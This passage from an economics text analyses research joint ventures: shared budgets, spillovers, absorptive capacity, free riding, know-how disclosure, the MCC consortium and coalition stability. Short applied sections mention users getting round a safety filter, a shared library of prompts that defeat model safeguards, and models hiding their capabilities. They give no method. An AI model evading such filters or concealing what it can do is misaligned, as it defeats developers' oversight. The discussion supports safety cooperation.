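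If each firm acts alone, both try the cheapest approaches, only one tries those with mid-range costs, and neither tries the most expensive. A joint venture runs each approach at most once, which frees money for approaches that neither firm would have tried.

Suppose the two firms from the first example, whose unit cost falls from 40 to 34 if the research succeeds, have ten equally likely approaches to try. Six cost 10, 12, 14, 15, 16.5 and 17, and the other four are too expensive for anyone. Success is worth 176 to a firm that succeeds alone, so an approach that only it tries, with a one-in-ten chance of success, is worth 17.6. An approach that the rival is already trying is worth 16. In a joint venture, success brings the two firms a combined 168, so each approach is worth 16.8 to them.

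Suppose each firm has a budget of 34 and pays 10% interest on anything it spends beyond that. Both firms try the first three approaches, and one of them borrows to try the fourth. Neither tries the fifth, which would cost 18.15 with interest. Together they spend 87, before interest, for a 40% chance of success. A joint venture has a pooled budget of 68 and can try the first five approaches for 67.5, without borrowing. The chance of success rises to 50%, while research spending falls by more than a fifth. Buyers gain from the higher chance of success and also because both firms can use any discovery. Brunner and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any venture that raises the chance of success also makes consumers better off.

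The result reverses if the firms have plenty of money. Acting separately, they would try all six approaches between them, because the sixth costs 17 and is worth 17.6 to the only firm trying it. The joint venture would stop at five, because the sixth is worth only 16.8 to the pair. Firms that share every success, as in the Kamien–Muller–Zang model, can no longer profit from getting ahead of each other. With the profits in this example, a venture can widen the search only if the interest rate is above about 5% and the pooled budget exceeds the cost of a single run of every approach the firms would have tried alone.

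If competition is weak enough, a joint venture raises the chance of success even without tight budgets. Brunner and colleagues call competition soft when a firm loses less profit from its rival also having the innovation than it gains when both improve together. This can happen when their products differ enough. The benefit doesn't require any spillover under either tight budgets or soft competition, so low spillover alone is not a reason to reject a joint venture that shares results.

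They also found that firms sometimes profit from ventures that reduce innovation, because the savings on duplicate projects outweigh the lower chance of success. Licensing also limits the benefit of a joint venture. If a firm that succeeds alone can sell a licence to its rival, it has more reason to try an expensive approach by itself, and a joint venture is less likely to improve on what the firms would have done separately.

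## Why members keep their own research: absorptive capacity

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that it would usually be a mistake for a member of a joint venture to close its own laboratory and rely on what the others found, because a firm needs its own researchers to make sense of other people's work. They called a firm's ability to understand and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. The models so far leave this out. In them, a firm receives its rivals' results whether or not it does any research itself.

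### Research as a way of learning

*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) proposed that firms do research both to make discoveries and to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) based the second reason on how people learn, which is by linking new material to what they already know. In one experiment, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who were learning LISP as their first language.

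One expert who follows outside research is not enough for a company if colleagues can't understand the expert's reports. New hires and consultants can solve only part of this problem, because using a new technique also takes knowledge of the firm's own products and routines, which people learn on the job.

Learning also builds on itself, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return to it, an outcome Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Catching up becomes more expensive each year, and the firm can no longer tell which developments matter, so it sees little reason to try.

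### The test on American firms

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested one of its implications. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where there is a lot to learn and learning is hard.

Cohen and Levinthal had data on research spending as a percentage of sales for 1,719 business units in 318 firms from 1975 to 1977. They combined this with a survey in which managers of research laboratories rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven sciences was to progress in their industry. The managers also rated how well firms could protect their innovations, and better protection was taken to mean smaller spillovers. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic sciences are less directed at the firm's particular problems.

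In one of Cohen and Levinthal's main estimates, an extra point of relevance was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales for a basic science and lower by 0.08% of sales for an applied science. Computer science was an exception. It is an applied field, but its estimate was similar to those of some basic sciences, which they attributed to its rapid progress.

Spillovers also discouraged research less in industries that relied more on basic science. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, two of the four industry groups large enough to study separately, research spending rose with spillovers, although the result fell just short of statistical significance under one of the estimation methods. This evidence is limited because it uses the type of science as a proxy for the difficulty of learning. Industries that draw on basic science may spend more simply because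 research is more profitable there.

### How learning changes the models

In the 1988 model, an extra unit of research raises a firm's market profit by 2(2 − β)q_i/3, so a higher spillover makes research less attractive. Suppose instead that what a firm receives is proportional to its own research, so that firm i gets βx_i x_j from firm j. The gain from an extra unit is then

2(2 + βx_j)q_i / 3

The spillover now has a plus sign, so a higher spillover encourages research. The extra unit of research still helps the rival, but it also lets the firm use more of the rival's work, and this second effect changes the firm's output twice as much as the first.

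Absorption can't keep rising in proportion to a firm's own research, because a firm can't absorb more than its rival knows. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) uses a curve that flattens out. If a firm must do its own research to absorb any of its rival's, it absorbs a share kx/(1 + kx), where x is its own research and k is how quickly it learns. The table applies this curve to the worked example from the 1988 model and compares it with a fixed spillover of the same size. Budgets are separate throughout.

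| Share of the rival's research that a firm receives | Research per firm, share fixed | Research per firm, share depends on own research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| Close to 100% | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When firms need to do their own research to learn from rivals, they do more of it at a spillover share of 25% or 50% than they would with no spillovers. The effect fades at higher shares. A firm that already understands nearly everything its rival does learns little more from extra research, while the rival still benefits from it. This is why Grünfeld finds that absorptive capacity raises research only if the learning effect is weak or the market is small. In a large market, firms already do so much research that doing more would barely improve their ability to learn from rivals.

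Firms can do more research than they would without spillovers and still do too little. In *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, Aghion and Jaravel stress that absorptive capacity does not close the gap between how much research firms choose to do and how much would be best for society.

The need for absorptive capacity weakens the argument for joint budgets. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, show that when absorption takes effort, a firm gets more out of its own research and relatively less out of its rivals'. The spillover that matters when comparing joint and separate budgets is the ratio of what a firm gets from its rivals' research to what it gets from its own, which is lower than β. With Grünfeld's curve in the example, joint budgets raise research only if each firm absorbs more than about 62% of the other's work, instead of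 50%. Leahy and Neary find that the case for joint ventures is weaker even when members share all their information.

### Broad and firm-specific research

Firms can also influence how much leaks by choosing what kind of research to do. Kamien and Zang added this choice to the model in a 2000 article, *Meet me halfway*. Wiethaus (2005), in *Business Strategies Towards the Creation, Absorption and Dissemination of New Technologies*, restates their formula for firm i's effective research:

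X_i = x_i + (1 − δ_i)(1 − δ_j) · β · x_i^(δ_i) · x_j^(1 − δ_i)

Here δ describes a firm's research approach, from 0 for broad research that anyone in the industry could use to 1 for research that suits only that firm. The first term is the firm's own research, and the rest is what it receives from its rival. The factor 1 − δ_i reflects that a firm with a very specific approach can use little of others' research, and 1 − δ_j reflects that a rival with a very specific approach produces little that others can use. As before, β is the natural spillover. The last two factors combine the two firms' research, with more weight on firm i's own research the more specific its approach is.

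Suppose firm j does 4 units of research, β is 0.8 and both firms have a δ of one half. Firm i then receives from firm j 0.4 times the square root of its own research. If firm i does no research, it receives nothing, even though its rival's results are available. With 1 unit of its own it receives 0.4, and with 4 units it receives 0.8.

If firm i's approach is completely broad, its own research drops out of the blend, and in this example it receives 1.6 units even if it does no research. So the formula matches Cohen and Levinthal's argument only when the receiving firm's approach is at least partly specific.

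Kamien and Zang concluded that firms with separate budgets choose firm-specific research approaches to avoid helping a rival, and choose broad ones only when there is no danger of doing so. Firms that set their budgets jointly choose broad approaches, because each then takes the other's benefit into account. On this view, one advantage of a joint budget is that it changes the kind of research members do as well as the amount.

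Wiethaus found a second stable outcome for firms with separate budgets. If one firm's approach is completely specific, no knowledge flows between the two, so the other gains nothing by being broad, and both stay specific. But if one firm is broad, the other usually does best by being broad too. The broad outcome is more profitable: in the running example with β = 0.8, each firm earns 13.20 when both are broad and 10.94 when both are specific. Part of the gain comes from avoiding an expensive research race, since each firm does 0.76 of research when both are broad, down from 1.25 when both are specific.

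As evidence, Wiethaus cites IBM, Intel, Motorola and AMD, which all adopted copper for the wiring inside chips although they could have pursued alternatives such as aluminium. The case is suggestive at best, since the firms may have chosen copper simply because it was better.

### Joint and private research in parallel

In most models, firms either cooperate or work alone, but large firms usually do both. Atallah (2004), in *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, models two firms that each have one joint project and one private project. The firms set spending on the joint projects to maximise their combined profit and can share the results, while each sets spending on its private project for itself.

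Private and joint research each make the other more worthwhile. In the running example, with a natural spillover of 0.2 and full sharing of joint results, doing both raises each firm's private research from 1.14 units to 1.52 and its joint research from 1.43 to 1.69. This effect comes from sales rather than absorptive capacity, since a firm with lower costs sells more and a further cut in unit cost then applies to more units.

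Atallah finds that joint projects take between 20% and 80% of research spending, depending on how much knowledge leaks and how much the firms share. The firms always do some joint and some private research, partly because Atallah assumes that each project has its own diminishing returns, which makes the first units of a second project cheap. If both drew on the same few specialists, a joint project could crowd out private work.

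### Does outside research replace in-house work?

If absorptive capacity matters, firms that use more outside research should keep or expand their own. Atallah cites work by Audretsch and colleagues, which found that firms use both in-house and outside research, and that in high-technology industries the conditions that increase in-house research also increase research done with or by others. Leahy and Neary list several studies that support absorptive capacity more directly. They find Wakelin's the most persuasive. It showed that innovating firms' exports responded more to other firms' research than non-innovators' exports did.

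But some firms may be better at research than others. They would spend more on it because they earn more from it, and they might also learn more from others, even if the spending didn't cause the learning. *R&D/Returns Causality* tests this by allowing firms to differ in how productive their own research is and in how much they gain from rivals' research. Once it accounts for these differences, absorptive capacity, the effect of a firm's research spending on its ability to benefit from spillovers, is no longer statistically significant.

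This is a serious objection to studies that compare the returns of high-spending and low-spending firms, and it could apply to Wakelin's innovators too. It is less damaging to Cohen and Levinthal's test of whether spending responds to industry-wide conditions. Their test shows that firms behave as if research helps them learn, but it doesn't establish that research does help them.

There is better evidence that using other people's work costs money. Wiethaus cites research by Mansfield and colleagues that put the average cost of imitating a product at up to 65% of the cost of developing the original. That figure includes pilot plants, equipment and starting up production as well as applied research, so a firm may need to spend heavily on absorption without doing much original research of its own.

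Both views imply that members of a joint venture need more than access to its results. Cohen and Levinthal use the cost of absorption to explain why joint ventures were more common in mature technologies than in fast-moving ones, and why ventures set up for basic research came under pressure to take on short-term work. They advise members in fast-moving fields to budget for in-house research on top of their contribution to the venture. SEMATECH, the American semiconductor consortium, is a well-known case for studying whether members do this.

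### A developer without a safety team

Suppose an AI developer with no safety team receives another developer's method for stopping a model from helping people make weapons. It gets a trained filter that scores users' requests, a set of test questions, and a paper explaining how the other company made them.

It could use the filter and the questions almost immediately. Cohen and Levinthal expected innovations built into equipment to spread faster than those that require the user to have expertise, and a finished filter is much like equipment.

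Other parts of the job would need in-house skill. Someone has to decide what score is high enough to refuse a request, because the original threshold was chosen for a different model with different users. If the new product works in more languages or can run code, someone has to check whether the filter still catches what it should. A good result on the test questions might mean that the model is safe, or only that the questions were in its training data. Users will also look for ways around the filter, so it will need retraining.

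The developer's engineers already know how to train models, so they should find it fairly easy to adopt safety methods close to ordinary training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their experience is less relevant to working out whether a model is hiding what it can do.

Lockout may be the larger problem. Without specialists, the developer may not notice that the filter has stopped working, or recognise a better method when one appears. Aghion and Jaravel add that when absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to build it, so this company might not hire anyone even if the library of shared methods grew. Hiring one specialist would help, but the engineers who run the model would also need enough background to act on that person's advice. Having some of them work alongside the other developer's safety team for several months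 would probably help more than sending them another paper.

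## Free riding inside a joint venture

Most of the models so far assume that firms do what they agree to do. In practice, members can't see much of what the others contribute, so a firm can sign an agreement and then free-ride, taking the benefit of the joint effort while contributing less than its share.

Suppose four firms each promise a shared laboratory $5 million, ten researchers for two years, and everything they already know about the problem. The laboratory can check that the money has arrived and count the researchers. It can't as easily tell whether a firm sent its best researchers or how hard they work, since good research often fails too. Withheld knowledge is even harder to detect, because the other members would have to know what the firm knows to notice that something was missing. A court can't enforce a promise if nobody can show that the firm broke it.

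### Contributions in a growing venture

Suppose n identical members work on a result that all can use. A unit of effort costs the member who supplies it 1 and gives every member a benefit of 60/X, where X is the total effort so far. The benefit per member falls from 2 when total effort is 30 to 0.5 when it is 120.

Each member counts only its own benefit, so contributions stop when the total, X, reaches 60, where another unit is worth exactly what it costs to the member contributing it. For the members together, another unit is worth 60n/X, so they would do best to continue until the total reaches 60n. The table assumes that they contribute equally.

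| Members | Contribution of each | Total effort | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 15 | 60 | 240 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 360 |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 720 |

The total stays at 60 however many firms join, because each new member's effort only replaces work that the others would have done. In a venture of four, each member would be 38 better off if they each gave 60 instead of 15. But if a firm expects the other three to give 60 each, it does best by giving nothing.

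The members in this example don't compete with one another. If they did, they would contribute even less, as in the earlier model where firms shared results but kept separate budgets.

Small differences between members can make the split of work very unequal. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that when each unit of effort costs the same, the member with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work. If one of the four members gains 66/X per unit instead of 60/X, it keeps contributing until the total reaches 66. The other three would have stopped at 60, so they contribute nothing. The split between real firms is unlikely to be this extreme, since each extra unit of research usually costs more than the last, but the firm with the most to gain can still expect to do more than its share.

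### Sum, weakest effort and best effort

In the example, a unit of effort is equally useful whoever supplies it. But Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for some shared goods only the smallest contribution counts, and for others only the largest.

AI safety work includes all three kinds. If developers build a shared library of prompts that get past their models' safeguards, the sum of their efforts counts, because each new prompt helps everyone. If every developer keeps a copy of the library, its secrecy depends on the weakest effort, since a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. If several laboratories look for a way to detect whether a model is hiding what it can do, and everyone then uses the method that works best, the best effort counts.

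Here are the results for four identical members with the same costs and benefits as before.

| What counts | Members acting separately | Best for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 15 each | 60 each |
| Weakest effort | Any equal amount up to 60 each | 60 each |
| Best effort | One gives 60, the others nothing | One gives 240, the others nothing |

When the result depends on the weakest effort, a member can't leave the work to others, because its shortfall lowers the result for everyone, including itself. But if each member expects another to stop at 20, none has a reason to do more than 20. A member with less at stake also holds the rest back. If one of the four gains only 30/X per unit, all four stop at 30, although 52.5 each would be best for the group.

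When only the best effort counts, every member would rather another did the work. The member that does it considers only its own benefit, so it stops at 60 instead of 240. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in a laboratory game where players moved in turn. As expected, free riding was lowest when the weakest effort counted and highest when the best effort counted.

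Varian finds that when the result depends on the weakest effort, members who act in turn and can see what the others have done reach the best of the possible outcomes. When the result depends on the sum of efforts, acting in turn never raises the total and may lower it, because a firm that moves first can contribute nothing and leave the work to a firm that values the result less. Asking members to announce their contributions one by one could therefore help with security but reduce total contributions to a shared library.

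### Withholding know-how

A firm's know-how may be the most useful thing it can bring to a joint venture, but it is also what its rivals would most like to have. *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991) models firms that can share knowledge before each tries to develop the same innovation. A firm can hide how much it knows but can't exaggerate it, because the others can check whatever it reveals. Each firm then privately chooses how much effort to put into development, and firms with more knowledge can succeed at lower cost.

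Knowledge in the model lies on a single scale, so the best-informed firm has nothing to learn from the others and needs some other reward for sharing. The venture could charge the others a large fee if they succeed, but they would then put too little effort into development.

Bhattacharya and colleagues propose a licence fee that avoids this. Suppose two firms each have a 40% chance of success under the best plan after full disclosure. The firm that reveals more becomes the leader and never pays a fee. If the other firm succeeds, it pays the leader 40% of the innovation's value. The leader then stays out of the market even if it has also succeeded, because a price war would wipe out the profit that pays the fee.

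The other firm therefore keeps 60 from a success, which is also what its success adds on average, since the leader fails 60% of the time. The leader gains from its own success only when the other firm fails, so it has the right incentive too. In larger ventures, if several of the other firms succeed, one of them gets the right to use the innovation and pays the leader its full value.

The licence fee may still be too small to make the leader share. Suppose the other firm knows so little that it would have only a 2% chance by itself, and that development costs rise with the square of the chance of success. A leader that reveals almost nothing would aim for a 65% chance and expect a profit of about 32. If it reveals everything, each firm has a 40% chance, and the leader's expected profit is only 28, including licence fees.

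An entry fee solves this problem. Before development starts, the other firm pays the leader 12, which is all the profit it expects to make. The leader now expects 40 if it shares everything and about 33 if it doesn't. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that an entry fee set this way always leads to full disclosure and the right amount of development, if the leader can also limit how many firms take part.

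Without an entry fee, licence fees guarantee full disclosure if each of N firms would have at least a 1/N chance of success even with the lowest possible level of knowledge (50% for two firms, 10% for ten). They also guarantee it in a sufficiently large venture if a small chance of success is cheap to obtain. In both cases, the leader can expect to collect enough in fees to make disclosure worthwhile. Licence fees can fail to secure full disclosure when few firms take part and superior knowledge is both rare and valuable, which is when sharing would help most.

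The contract has other weaknesses. Competition authorities may object to firms charging rivals for the right to do research or excluding them from it. Some firms may be unable to afford the entry fee. Without entry fees, the leader may share too much, because it earns the most when several other firms succeed, even though a second success adds nothing for society.

An impartial overseer must also decide which firm revealed the most. That may be impossible if one developer knows more about testing models and another more about training them. D'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet extended the analysis to such cases in *Knowledge as a public good*. According to *Cooperation in R&D*, a 2012 review by Bhattacharya, d'Aspremont and colleagues, unrestricted fees can still produce full disclosure when members' knowledge is complementary, but some firms may prefer not to take part.

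In *Disclosure of know-how in research joint ventures*, Perez-Castrillo and Sandonis (1997) studied a joint project in which nobody can verify what the partners disclose. Macho Stadler explains in a survey of research contracts that sharing know-how lowers the project's expected cost but makes the partner a stronger competitor afterwards. Some profitable ventures never start because the firms expect each other to withhold know-how, and others go ahead with too little sharing.

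The contracts in this model may include heavy fines if the project fails, because the partners can observe failure but not disclosure. Suppose that sharing raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 80%, and that success is worth 30 to the firm. Sharing then gains the firm 9 on average but loses it 12 in later sales, so it holds back. A fine of 15 for failure raises the gain from sharing to 13.5, more than the 12 it loses. But a firm that shares everything still has a 20% chance of paying the fine. Two partners also can't fine each other the same amount, because the payments would cancel out.

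### The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation

A group of American electronics firms founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 in response to Japanese competition. It was the first for-profit research consortium in the United States. The IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* describes a difficult start under its first head, Admiral Bobby Inman.

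The founders were at first reluctant to send MCC their best researchers. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest the founders may have feared that these researchers would reveal more than they learned. That fits the disclosure models, but the motive is a guess, and a firm might also keep its best researchers because it needs them for its own products.

Members also kept their own research programmes, which MCC did not restrict. This is weaker evidence of free riding than the quality of the researchers they sent to MCC, since a firm needs its own researchers to use a consortium's results. Sending less capable people would have made it harder to produce results and to transfer them back to the member firms.

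Inman turned down many of the candidates members proposed and hired much of the staff from outside. This gave MCC more control over quality, but outside recruits had no ties to the firms that were supposed to use their work. Gibson, Smilor and Avery (1989), in *R&D consortia and technology transfer*, examined how technology moved between MCC and its members, and drew attention to the method of transfer, who initiates it and whether contact continues. Later managers moved MCC towards shorter projects that members could fund individually. A firm that pays only for projects it wants has less opportunity to free-ride, but also less reason to support general research that would help everyone. MCC stopped operating in 2000.

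### Possible remedies

A central laboratory with its own staff, as at MCC, doesn't depend on the quality of the researchers its members second, but it still needs the members' know-how. Pastor and Sandonis (2002), in *Research joint ventures vs. cross licensing agreements*, compare a joint venture with cross-licensing, in which each firm does part of the project in its own laboratory and licenses its results to the other. The joint venture gives better incentives and spreads know-how more widely, but cross-licensing can do better if the partners in a joint venture would hold back what they know. Majewski, in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, found that American consortia organize research in several ways, including outsourcing it and dividing it into separate tasks. Dividing the work also makes it easier to see which member failed to deliver.

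Ownership rules may help too. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999), in *Know-How Disclosure and Incomplete Contracts*, make a case for joint ownership in which each partner has a veto. A firm risks less by teaching its partner what it knows if the partner can't exploit the joint result alone. But a veto over the project would not stop the partner from using that knowledge elsewhere.

Matching rules work well for contributions that members can measure. In the four-member example, suppose that each unit one firm gives commits each of the others to give a unit too. A firm that gives 1 unit then gets 4 units of effort, so it is willing to continue until each member has given 60, which is best for the group. This is practical for cash or computing time, but if the rule covers the number of researchers, members can meet it by sending weaker ones.

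Government matching funds have similar limits. Between 1991 and 2007, the US Advanced Technology Program paid half the cost of selected joint ventures in return for supervision and extensive reporting. The ventures still failed to break even, apparently because too many partners were potential rivals and would not work together on development.

Outside auditors can check spending, staff time and security more easily than they can discover what a firm is withholding. Even partial checks can be valuable. Macho Stadler describes a model by Gandal and Scotchmer in which firms differ in research ability and keep it private. If their effort is observable, a contract can still make research efficient by paying firms at the start and again once it is clear who made the discovery. A contract can't do this if effort is also hidden.

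Audits matter most when the outcome depends on the member that makes the least effort. Varian shows that making one member compensate the others for every failure is generally not enough, because members that expect full compensation have no reason to be careful, and their carelessness can cause the failure. A better rule sets a standard of care and makes a member pay only if it fell short. After a theft of the shared prompt library, for example, an auditor could check whether each developer had met the agreed security standard. With a standard, members also know what to expect of one another.

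A firm could instead commit to disclosing its know-how before its partners do. Sandonis (2003), in *Unilateral commitments to disclose know-how in research joint ventures*, found that this can lead the others to cooperate, but only if the firms' technologies are complementary, their absorptive capacity is not very high and the innovation is of intermediate value.

If the venture lasts, members can also punish free riding by withdrawing their own effort. Suppose the four members have agreed to give 60 each every year. A member that gives nothing gains 43 that year. If the others find out at the end of the year and all four go back to giving 15 each, the cheating member loses 38 in every later year. It is worse off overall if the venture would otherwise have lasted at least two more years. But if the cheating goes unnoticed for three years, the member gains 128, and cancelling that out would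 take more than three further years of lost cooperation. Repeated dealing therefore protects visible contributions better than it gets firms to disclose what they know.

Firms that have exchanged secrets can also discipline a partner by threatening to pass its secrets to outsiders. The threat is strongest when the knowledge is easy to transfer and many outsiders could use it. It would be a poor way to enforce an agreement on dangerous AI capabilities, because carrying it out could cause the harm the members joined forces to prevent.

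## Who joins, who stays out and who leaves

A firm can also free-ride on a venture by staying out and using results that leak. Other firms want to join but can't get in. Economists analyse both problems using stable coalitions, which are groups that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If members can turn applicants away, a group can also be stable when an outsider would gain by joining but the members would lose by admitting it.

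### Three firms

Suppose firms A, B and C have each made a different discovery that cuts unit cost by 6, from 40 to 34, and the savings add up for a firm that has more than one. The price is again 100 minus total sales. The table shows what happens if only A and B share their discoveries, with different amounts leaking to C, and what happens if all three share. A and B don't get C's discovery unless C joins.

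| Arrangement | Unit cost of A and B | Unit cost of C | Profit of A and B, each | Profit of C | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 34 | 34 | 272 | 272 | 0 |
| A and B share, nothing leaks | 28 | 34 | 380 | 182 | 153 |
| A and B share, three quarters leaks to C | 28 | 25 | 298 | 410 | 274 |
| A and B share, everything leaks to C | 28 | 22 | 272 | 506 | 315 |
| All three share | 22 | 22 | 380 | 380 | 486 |

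When nothing leaks, C strongly wants to join, but A and B are exactly indifferent. C's discovery would cut their costs by 6 each, but their discoveries would cut C's costs by 12 and make C a stronger competitor. For A and B, these effects cancel out.

A small change in C's discovery breaks the tie. If it saves only 4 per unit, A and B earn 400 each without C and 361 each with C, so they refuse to let C join. They want C only if its discovery saves more than 6. C wants to join only if its discovery saves less than 18, because above that it would give away more than it gets. All three therefore agree to share only when C's discovery saves between 6 and 18 per unit, which makes it better than the others' but not far better.

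Leakage makes A and B more willing to admit C but makes C less willing to join. If any of their results leak, A and B prefer to have C inside, because C already benefits from their work and as a member would contribute its own. But if more than two thirds leaks, C does better outside. At three quarters, staying out gives C the lowest costs in the industry, because it has most of their results as well as a discovery it keeps to itself.

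### Ventures that stay too small

*Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly* (Poyago-Theotoky, 1995) models firms that also choose how much research to do. Members share all their results and set their research budgets jointly, and they admit another firm only if their own profits rise. The venture usually ends up smaller than the socially best size, which in this model is the whole industry. This finding depends on the assumptions that a newcomer gets all the venture's results and that existing members can refuse to admit a newcomer.

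Poyago-Theotoky judged the best size for a joint venture by the firms' combined profits and left out buyers. *Coordination Costs* (Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak, 2006) included buyers in a version where nothing leaks to outsiders. The best size is then smaller than the whole industry, except in the smallest industries, and the actual size is smaller still. In an industry of three firms, two join, but three would be best. With ten firms, six join and nine would be best, and with 20 firms, 11 join and 16 would be best.

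Falvey and colleagues then assumed that research becomes more expensive as membership grows, because large groups are hard to run. They cite interviews about 18 publicly funded American ventures in car manufacturing, in which one participant complained of scheduling meetings a year in advance. If a member's cost for a given amount of research rises in proportion to the number of members, the venture in a 20-firm industry shrinks from 11 members to 8, while the best size stays at 16. Coordination costs therefore explain some of the reluctance to expand, but they aren't evidence that small ventures are the right size.

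### Open membership or membership by consent

One way to stop members from keeping useful firms out is to require them to accept any firm willing to follow the rules. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) supports this remedy. Under open membership, the whole industry joins, which is also best for society. When members can refuse applicants, they often stop admitting firms before everyone has joined, to keep their rivals' costs high. In one example with four firms, society loses 21.5% of the possible benefit because of exclusion.

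An entry fee can sometimes solve the problem, because the excluded firm has a lot to gain. It would work in the three-firm example with C's weaker discovery, where C gains 217 by joining and A and B lose only 39 each. But it can fail in larger industries. Suppose six firms each have a discovery that saves 3 per unit. If five share, the six firms together earn about 772. If the sixth joins, they earn only 745, because lower prices pass more of the savings to buyers. No fee the sixth firm could afford would then compensate the other five.

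How much members lose by admitting another firm depends on how much its contribution adds. Yi finds that the whole industry may join, even when members can refuse applicants, if each contribution is worth much more than the one before. Exclusion is more likely if each is worth less than the one before. In one such case, the venture always leaves out exactly one firm when the industry has three to seven.

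These results assume that outsiders receive nothing. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi 1998; final version Yi and Shin 2000) assumes nearly the opposite. In its model, findings leak to every firm at the same high rate, and the agreement only sets research budgets. Joining therefore gives a firm no extra knowledge but commits it to more research.

In the worked example from the 1988 model, a firm can earn more by leaving the group. Suppose there are five firms and all research findings spill over to rivals. If all five set their research budgets jointly, each earns 4.26. A firm that leaves can cut its research from 1.06 units to 0.18 and still use what the others discover. It earns 4.69, even though the others also cut back.

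In this setting, membership by consent does better than open membership. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, explains that under open membership, firms in a large group can move to a smaller one that does less research. If the smaller group can refuse them, they have to stay or work alone, so the large group stays together and does more research. However, in Yi and Shin's simulations of up to nine firms, neither rule got the whole industry to join when there were five or more firms.

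Requiring open membership helps when members are keeping other firms out of something valuable, but it can do harm when firms stay out to avoid doing their share.

### How leakage changes the size of a venture

Atallah (2000), in *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures*, covers the cases between these extremes. Members choose how much to share with each other, and a fraction k of what they share leaks to outsiders. With M members and N outsiders, members share everything if k is below

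(N + 1)(M − 1) / NM

and nothing if it is above. For two members and ten outsiders, the limit is 0.55. Once members outnumber outsiders by at least one, they share whatever the leakage, because each gets so much from the others. Larger ventures are therefore more willing to share.

Atallah worked out the stable size for an industry of ten firms whose members can block entry.

| Leakage to outsiders | Members | Socially best number | What members share |
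|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 8 or 9 | Everything |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 7 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 | Everything |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 | 10 | Everything |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Nothing |

When leakage is 0.7 or lower, the venture's members keep out firms that want to join. As leakage rises, excluding a rival protects members less, so they admit more firms. At 0.8 and 0.9, every firm joins. When everything leaks, the venture shrinks to two firms that share nothing, because outsiders no longer have a reason to join.

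More leakage always leads each member to do less research, even when the venture grows, as it does at a leakage of 0.8. Society still does best at that level because results reach every firm.

### Networks of two-firm agreements

Firms often cooperate through separate agreements with individual partners instead of one large venture. *R&D Networks* (Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez, 2000) models these agreements as a network in which each link lets two firms use each other's results, but not the results of each other's other partners. Links cost nothing, and every firm sets its own research budget. A network is stable if no firm gains by cutting a link and no two unlinked firms would both gain by adding one.

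The problem here is too many agreements rather than too few members. The table uses the costs from the 1988 worked example for four firms and assumes that leakage occurs only through links.

| Links per firm | Research per firm | Cut in unit cost | Profit per firm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3.21 | 50.7 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 4.24 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 4.75 | 60.3 |
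| 3 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 4.63 | 56.3 |

Each time a firm agrees to share research with another rival, its research gives it less of an advantage, so the firm does less of it. When all four firms share with one another, unit costs fall no further than if none of them shared. The firms and society would be better off if each firm had only two partners, but that network isn't stable. Two firms that aren't partners can raise their profits from 4.75 to 5.74 each by sharing, which lowers the other two firms' profits to 3.74 each. Those two then become partners as well, and all four end up with 4.63 each.

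The result depends on the firms being rivals and being able to make agreements without their other partners' consent. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez find that if the firms sell in separate markets, more links lead to more research, and linking every pair of firms is both stable and best.

Whether all firms collaborate also depends on how alike they are. *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2025) models firms that differ in how much they get from a given research budget. When the gap is large, strong firms refuse to collaborate with weak ones, and the stable network splits into a strong cluster and a weak one. In the paper's simulations, society does better with these clusters than with a network linking every firm, because firms with fewer links do more research. A subsidy that helped weak firms catch up could therefore do harm by making the network that links every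 firm stable.

### Which firms join together

Similar results appear in models of a single venture. *Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010) considers three unequal firms that can share technology but set their own budgets. It finds that either the two most efficient firms share or all three do, so the least efficient firm risks exclusion, like C with its weaker discovery.

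*Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures* (Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues, 2002) argues that a moderate cost gap between firms can favour cooperation. A large gap reduces the gain from sharing, because a firm with much lower costs than its partner would rather keep a discovery to itself. But it also makes replacing two duplicate laboratories with one less risky. For a given average cost, two unequal firms earn more together than two equal ones, so they lose less if the single laboratory fails.

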